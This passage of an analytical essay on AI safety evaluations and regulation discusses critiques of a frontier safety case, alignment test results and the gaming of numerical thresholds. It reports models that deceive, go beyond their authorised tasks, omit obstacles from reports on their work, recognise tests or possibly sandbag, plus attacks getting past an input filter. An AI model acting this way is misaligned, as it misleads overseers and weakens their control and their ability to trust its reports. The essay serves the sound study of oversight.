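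The reviewers also disputed the claim that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. Google DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from causing such harm. But in at least two cases, one bad software change got past ordinary controls without anyone hiding anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

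CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Both incidents were accidents, whereas a scheming model would have to make a harmful change look innocent. That takes some stealth, but perhaps much less than the most skilled humans have.

If the reviewers are right, running more stealth tests would add little. In an invented example, suppose the tests make a reader 95% confident that the model lacks exceptional stealth, but the reader is only 60% confident that severe harm requires it. If the two doubts are independent, this argument justifies only 57% confidence in its conclusion, and perfect tests would raise that to 60%.

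The tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro performs poorly on these tasks, but Barrett and colleagues found only weak support for the claim that it lacks the same abilities in real use. Google DeepMind had not shown that the model wasn't sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on the tests. The safety case also did not specify which tools and memory the model would have, or whether "internal deployment" meant a small team or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It set no conditions for when its conclusion would lapse, although developers are working to improve some of the abilities Google DeepMind says the model lacks.

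Two further criticisms concern human oversight and the development process. Google DeepMind compared overseeing AI with overseeing employees, but an AI system can work faster than people can check it, and its supervisors may tire or trust it too much. The safety case also relied on tests of the finished product, without evidence about how the company had developed it. Feakins and colleagues made the same objection to AI safety cases in general.

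The reviewers praised the clear main claim, the thoughtful evaluations and the decision to make those evaluations public. They called the safety case unusually explicit about its structure and some of the ways it could fail, and said its gaps reflected the state of the field. Google DeepMind had little contact with the reviewers beyond clarifying the main claim and commenting on a draft, so it may have had answers it never published. Some reviewers had also never worked on a safety case.

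Google DeepMind disclosed enough for critics to publish a long list of faults, while companies that disclosed less avoided such scrutiny. Barrett and colleagues worried that their criticism could discourage developers from sharing safety cases. A regulator that rewarded detailed arguments, even flawed ones, would reduce that risk.

### Results that cost the developer something

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is some of the strongest evidence against the prediction. The model had been due for release in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

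OpenAI gave up the launch, although a developer that cared only about acceptance could have blamed the tests, changed them and tried again. OpenAI was also under investigation in California over the Hugging Face break-in, so releasing a model with known alignment problems might have harmed it more than the delay. The decision therefore shows that a developer will act on an unwelcome result when the stakes are high enough, but it is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do under less scrutiny.

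Seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol and again published some unwelcome results. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. OpenAI had little to gain from disclosing this. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it, so the finding weakens the company's other alignment results.

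OpenAI has also started to use safety cases in its own decisions. In November it wrote that a model must pass one review before moving from research to staff use and another before release, and that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. Even so, safety cases can become paperwork exercises, as the Nimrod aircraft's did. Further public reviews like the one of Google DeepMind's safety case would help outsiders judge whether OpenAI's arguments are sound.

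Anthropic's virology trial is further evidence against the prediction, because no law specifically required it. The result was also unwelcome for a company that has to show its model is safe, since people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people using the earlier Opus 4.6. But Anthropic already treated its models as needing safeguards against helping with biological weapons, so the result threatened its plans less than it would have if the company had claimed its model was harmless.

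In September 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The change went against the company's interest, but the summary gives no probability for either term, so readers can't tell how much more evidence would move the assessment to "moderate".

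### Innocent explanations for weak evidence

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an agenda for safety research, describes the evaluation of frontier models as "not fully mature", partly because their abilities are so broad and depend on context, and says that the worst behaviour testers find is usually only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. These limits explain much of companies' reliance on judgement and would make any honest developer hesitate to promise a precise pass mark, but they don't explain why Google left out experts' scores that researchers had already measured.

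Tests also become too easy as models improve. Mythos Preview scored 57% on the virology test, compared with 22% for experts, so that benchmark can no longer show that a leading model lacks expert knowledge. Epoch AI concluded that existing evaluations make AI-enabled biological risks plausible but aren't strong evidence that models let amateurs develop weapons. It considered Anthropic's 2025 precautions largely justified and thought that harder tests might be needed. Saturated benchmarks should therefore lead developers to produce more expensive evidence, and Anthropic's trial is consistent with this.

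*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that secrecy about dangerous-capability tests can keep hazardous information from spreading, but also makes the tests harder to verify and compare. Reed and colleagues gave companies credit for details withheld on security grounds if a third party vouched for those details. They also pointed out that a company can publish one example question with the dangerous parts removed, as OpenAI had done. Security is therefore a poor reason to omit every example, though it is a good reason to withhold a full set of biology questions.

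The pace of model releases is the best innocent explanation for the shortage of long trials. Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Mythos 5 in June, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. The trial by Hong and colleagues took eight months, longer than the time between the first and last of these releases. A company releasing models at that pace couldn't run a similar trial on each one before release, even if it had no interest in avoiding bad news.

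A trial of an older model can still help developers interpret the benchmark scores of newer ones. Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit from an older model, while Anthropic found a clear benefit from a newer one. But the two trials used different tasks and participants, so it's unclear whether the models improved or Anthropic's tasks were easier to help with. Developers could distinguish between these explanations by repeating the same trial every year or two, without delaying any release.

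## What clearer standards do to the evidence

A regulator could require every leading developer to repeat the same uplift trial each year and announce in advance what result would block a release. Developers would know what evidence to produce, and outsiders could compare one model with the next. But developers could also prepare for that specific trial, and their models' results might improve more than the models' safety.

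### When to fix the content in advance

Lawyers distinguish rules, which specify what the law requires before anyone acts, from standards, which leave a court or official to decide that afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, and a ban on driving too fast for the conditions is a standard.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of rules and standards. A rule usually costs more to write because someone has to work out the details first. A standard costs more to use because each person it covers has to interpret it, and an official has to interpret it again when judging the case. A rule is therefore worth writing when many similar cases will come up. It is also cheaper for people to find out what a rule requires, so Kaplow expects them to follow it more closely.

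Suppose, using invented numbers, that a detailed protocol for uplift trials costs $5 million to write, and that without one, each assessment costs an extra $200,000 in lawyers' and assessors' time. The protocol would pay for itself after 25 assessments, which would take a little over six months in an industry that does 48 a year. If new models made the protocol obsolete after four months, it would have saved only $3.2 million.

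Kaplow treats the amount of detail as separate from the choice between a rule and a standard, since a rule can be short and a standard elaborate. A regulator could therefore settle in one sentence who has to prove what, and still leave the test methods open.

A regulator can also learn by waiting. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) models a regulator that doesn't know how much compliance costs each firm. Under a standard, the regulator can watch what firms do and set a more suitable requirement later, though firms that guessed wrong then have to adjust. This works badly when some firms are large relative to the market, because they choose their actions to influence the eventual requirement. Frontier AI has about a dozen developers, so each of them is large in this sense. A developer that could easily afford a trial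 might not run it, to keep the regulator from learning how affordable trials are.

### Medical devices and published guidance

The best evidence that clarity helps comes from high-risk medical devices. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first device of a new kind spent 34%, or 7.2 months, longer in regulatory approval than the devices that followed it. That implies about 28 months for the first device and 21 for a later one. Stern estimates that a delay this long costs at least 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

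Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel a device's technology was and much more to do with procedure. In an earlier version of the study, approval times for later entrants fell by about 40% on average after the regulator published formal guidance on what an application should contain and how staff would evaluate it.

Some of that 40% may not come from the guidance. Regulators probably write guidance first for the devices they understand best, and they would have reviewed those faster anyway. Stern measured how long approvals took, not the quality of the evidence. A regulator can speed up approvals by asking for less evidence, so the study doesn't show that companies ran better trials or that patients were safer.

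Smaller companies were less likely to be first to seek approval for a new kind of device, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*. The first company spends time and money finding out what the regulator will accept, and its competitors then benefit from the answer. The first developer to take a safety case for a new kind of model to an auditor or an IVO would be in the same position. The delay would hurt it more than it hurts a device maker, because AI models go out of date much faster.

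### Laboratory and road emissions of cars

European carmakers show what can happen when a test is precise and everyone knows what it involves. To certify a new car's carbon dioxide emissions, they ran it on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed sequence of speeds. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared the official figures with fuel records from more than a million cars. It found that new cars' emissions on the road exceeded their laboratory figures by less than 10% in 2001 and by about 40% by the mid-2010s.

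Official emissions from the average new car fell by roughly 30% over this period. Once we allow for the growing gap between laboratory and road results, emissions on the road fell by only about a tenth. The test did push carmakers towards cleaner cars, but most of the official improvement appeared only in the laboratory.

The gap between fuel use in the laboratory test and on the road became four times as large in fifteen years. Drivers' habits can explain why a gap existed, but they didn't change enough to explain that growth. Carmakers had found legal ways to do well in the laboratory, such as fitting systems that switch the engine off when the car stops, which saved more fuel in the test than in most real driving. Volkswagen's software, which cut other pollutants only when it detected a test, was illegal. The EU introduced a more realistic laboratory test in 2017. Under the new test, the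 gap grew from about 8% for cars from 2018 to about 14% for cars from 2022.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

The nearest equivalent in AI is xAI's rule against releasing a model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a benchmark of 1,000 questions that put a model under pressure to lie. In one question, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a visitor asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The testers then ask the model about the mammoths again without the role. They count an answer as a lie only if it explicitly contradicts a belief the model holds consistently, so a model can avoid being counted as lying by dodging the question.

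xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) set this limit, but the company later changed both the limit and the measure.

| Model | Date | Measure | Dishonesty rate | Published limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | MASK | 71.9% | 50% |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | MASK | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | 50% |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | MASK | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | 50% |
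| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | "Modified" MASK | 27% | 50% |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% | None |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% | None |

The limit made no exception for coding models. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) nevertheless said the 71.9% was not a serious concern, because the company had built the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. xAI suggested that the model's safety training, which taught it to answer any request that didn't show clear criminal intent, might be partly responsible. But it acknowledged that people could use the model for general chat, and gave that as its reason for running most of its usual tests.

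Grok 4 Fast also exceeded the limit when it answered without reasoning first. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that adding an instruction to be truthful cut the rates to 21% and 54%, which left one above the limit. xAI deployed the model without this instruction and advised developers of sensitive applications to add it themselves.

In December 2025, xAI kept the 50% limit on dishonesty in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which it wrote to comply with SB 53. Six months later, it replaced that document with the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which has no numerical limits. Under the new framework, the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

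SB 53 gives a company a reason to make this change, since it can be fined for breaking a limit it has published but not for failing to publish one. xAI also had a good technical reason to stop relying on the old scores. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) explains that MASK-Rectified no longer counts an answer as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. A false answer given while playing a zoo's marketing assistant, for example, is little evidence that a model is deceptive. The card also calls the new score a release indicator, not a pass/fail result.

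Readers can't tell from the new scores how much more honest the models have become, because the drop from 49% to 0.67% could come mostly from better behaviour or mostly from the new grading. xAI could find out with little effort by grading Grok 4.1's old answers in the new way. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has a similar problem. It compares the 27% with 43% for the older Grok 4, the same figure xAI had already reported for that model on the original test, and it doesn't describe how the test was modified.

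xAI's other numerical limit was ambiguous even while it was in force. Models had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the model's input filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions, but 20% when the questions came with an attack designed to get past it. The framework didn't specify whether the limit applied to attacks. (The model itself may have refused some of the questions that the filter missed, so neither figure is the true answer rate.)

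Outsiders can check even less with the numbers gone. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* places that model below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous knowledge, but the public framework doesn't state them.

### Results just below a limit

A single score just under a limit, such as Grok 4.1's 49% against a limit of 50%, is weak evidence of gaming, because some honest scores will also fall near the limit. On 1,000 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about three points, so a model with a true rate of 51% would score below 50% by chance about a quarter of the time. xAI also published two results well above its limit, which a company determined to look compliant would have avoided.

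A cluster of such results would be more informative. If nobody is aiming at the limit, about as many scores should fall just above it as just below. Before xAI modified the test, it had reported six scores for models in their usual configurations, including the 43% for Grok 4. Three were within five points below the limit and none were within five points above. If each of the three had an even chance of falling on either side, all three would fall below the limit one time in eight, so this doesn't prove that anyone was aiming at it. With 20 such scores, the chance of at least 18 falling below the limit would be about one in 5,000.

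Even that would not prove misconduct. A developer that keeps training its model until it passes will also produce scores just under the limit, and a limit is supposed to encourage such training. Retesting until a score passes by luck, or withholding the failures, would create the same pattern. An assessor could distinguish these cases by giving the models new questions of the same kind, since only a real improvement would carry over. In Gujarat, the readings just below the pollution limit became convincing evidence only when back-checks produced different readings.

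### When some uncertainty helps

A few economists argue that uncertainty about exactly where a legal threshold lies can be useful. Lang (2016), in *Legal Uncertainty as a Welfare Enhancing Screen*, gives an example from EU competition law, which exempts certain agreements between companies if their market shares are below 30%. Officials may define the market differently from the company, so a firm with 25% can't be sure it is exempt, and a firm with 35% might escape a penalty.

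Suppose the penalty is $10 million and a firm just below the line has a 30% chance of being penalized (invented numbers). It expects to lose $3 million, so it signs the agreement only if it would gain more than that. A firm just above the line, with a 70% chance of a penalty, signs only if it would gain more than $7 million. If the line were certain, every firm below it would sign, however little it gained, and a firm above it would sign only if it gained more than $10 million. Uncertainty therefore discourages the borderline agreements that firms would gain least from and allows some that they would gain most from, without the regulator having to find out what each firm would gain.

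This argument transfers poorly to frontier AI. Lang assumes that among firms in the same circumstances, those with more to gain don't cause more harm, but with AI models, greater capability may bring both higher profits and greater danger. The penalty also has to be large enough to deter developers, and a 70% chance of a $1 million fine would stop almost no frontier launch.

*Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty* (Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci, 2024) shows how uncertainty about a legal requirement can make it work better for firms with different costs. Suppose a firm's expected accident costs are 100 divided by the units of care it takes. A firm that pays 1 per unit of care should take 10 units, and one that pays 4 should take 5. A court that can't observe these costs requires 6.3 units, the right amount for a firm with average costs, and makes any firm that falls short pay for its accidents.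 If the firms know the requirement, both take 6.3 units. If they think it could be anywhere between 2.3 and 10.3, the first takes 10.3 units and the second 5.7, so both end up closer to the right amount.

Firms may also guess what is reasonable from their own situation, which Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci call projection. A developer with its own biology laboratory might assume that any responsible company runs uplift trials, while a small one might assume that nobody expects them. Each would then do roughly what suits its own costs. Projection should be weaker among AI developers, which can read each other's system cards and pay lawyers to tell them what others do.

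In both models, the firm knows what kind of effort counts and is unsure only how much is enough. Neither model therefore justifies a rule that leaves a developer unsure whether assessors want a trial or another benchmark. If uncertainty becomes too great, firms may still give up, as in Calfee and Craswell's model.

### Ways to be clearer without fixing the test

A regulator has several ways to reduce ambiguity about evidence while leaving developers and assessors free to change the tests.

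| Tool | Distortion it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting template | Developers leave out details that outsiders need to judge a result | Staff time, and a risk that filling in the form becomes the goal |
| Tests registered in advance | Developers choose what to report after seeing the results | Less freedom to follow up surprises |
| Stated burden of proof | Developers read inconclusive results in their own favour | Unneeded safeguards, or missed dangers, depending on who bears the burden |
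| Held-out tests | Developers prepare for known questions | New questions to write and keep secret, with results outsiders can't easily check |
| Agency guidance | Developers guess what assessors want, and the first to try pays most | Expert staff, and frequent revision |
| Minimum framework requirements | Developers shorten or blur the promises that bind them | Standard wording that companies can copy |

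STREAM, the checklist that Reed and colleagues applied to three model reports in 2025, is the easiest of these to adopt. Their review showed that a checklist can reveal gaps in reporting, but it didn't test whether companies produce better evidence when they have to fill one in. A developer could also complete the checklist perfectly for a weak benchmark.

The evidence for registration is stronger and comes from medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of heart disease treatments, all funded by a US government institute. In 2000, researchers began to register their main outcome in advance. Of the 30 trials published before then, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published afterwards. Treatments may have become harder to improve on, but this is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

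An AI developer could register the version of the model it will test, the number of attempts, the scoring rules and when it will stop testing. It could still run other tests if it labelled them as unplanned. Registration can't stop a developer from testing privately first and registering only the tests it expects to pass, so an assessor would also need access to the logs.

A burden of proof is easy to state, and stating it can reverse a decision. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the plausible effect of the AI models ranged from 0.74 to 2.6 times the usual chance of success. A developer required to show that its models did not double a novice's chances would fail on this result, because the range extends above 2. The same developer would pass if an assessor had to show that the models helped at all, because the range also includes values below 1. xAI would also fail if it had to show that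 Grok 4.1's true rate was below 50%, because the margin of error around its 49% result extends to about 52%.

Anthropic's old policy put the burden of proof on the company, which is why it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4. This is only one case, and Anthropic could add the safeguards and still launch the model. A developer that stood to lose a whole launch would have much more reason to argue that it had met the burden.

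In a held-out test, developers know the subject but not the questions. Suppose an assessor announces ten topics in biology and will examine two of them, chosen at random. A developer that prepares its model on only two has a one in 45 chance of picking the right pair, so it does better to work on all ten. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci cite a 2018 model by Ederer and colleagues that similarly found that uncertainty about how much each measure will count can reduce gaming. The Gujarat back-checks are the best practical evidence, because auditors didn't know which readings someone would repeat, but the back-checks were only one part of that experiment.

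Stern's study is the main evidence for agency guidance, but it measured speed. The EU ruling on aquatic tests for chemicals also supports guidance, though it affected few new substances. Guidance suits AI better than legislation does because an agency can revise it without a new law. The agency would need staff who understand the tests, and it would have to compete with developers for the few people who do.

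Minimum requirements for frameworks would address what happened to xAI's limits. California could require each company to state a measurable limit in its framework, or to explain publicly why it removed one. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California has to make as it implements SB 53. The state could start from the best commitments that Stelling and colleagues found in existing frameworks.

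METR (2025) published an example framework, drawn mainly from the EU's Code of Practice, that any developer may reuse. It would save a small company a lot of work, but adopting the right vocabulary is much easier than committing to a limit. xAI's June 2026 framework follows the Code closely, with "state-of-the-art" evaluations, risk tiers and safety margins, and it contains fewer numbers than the company's previous version.
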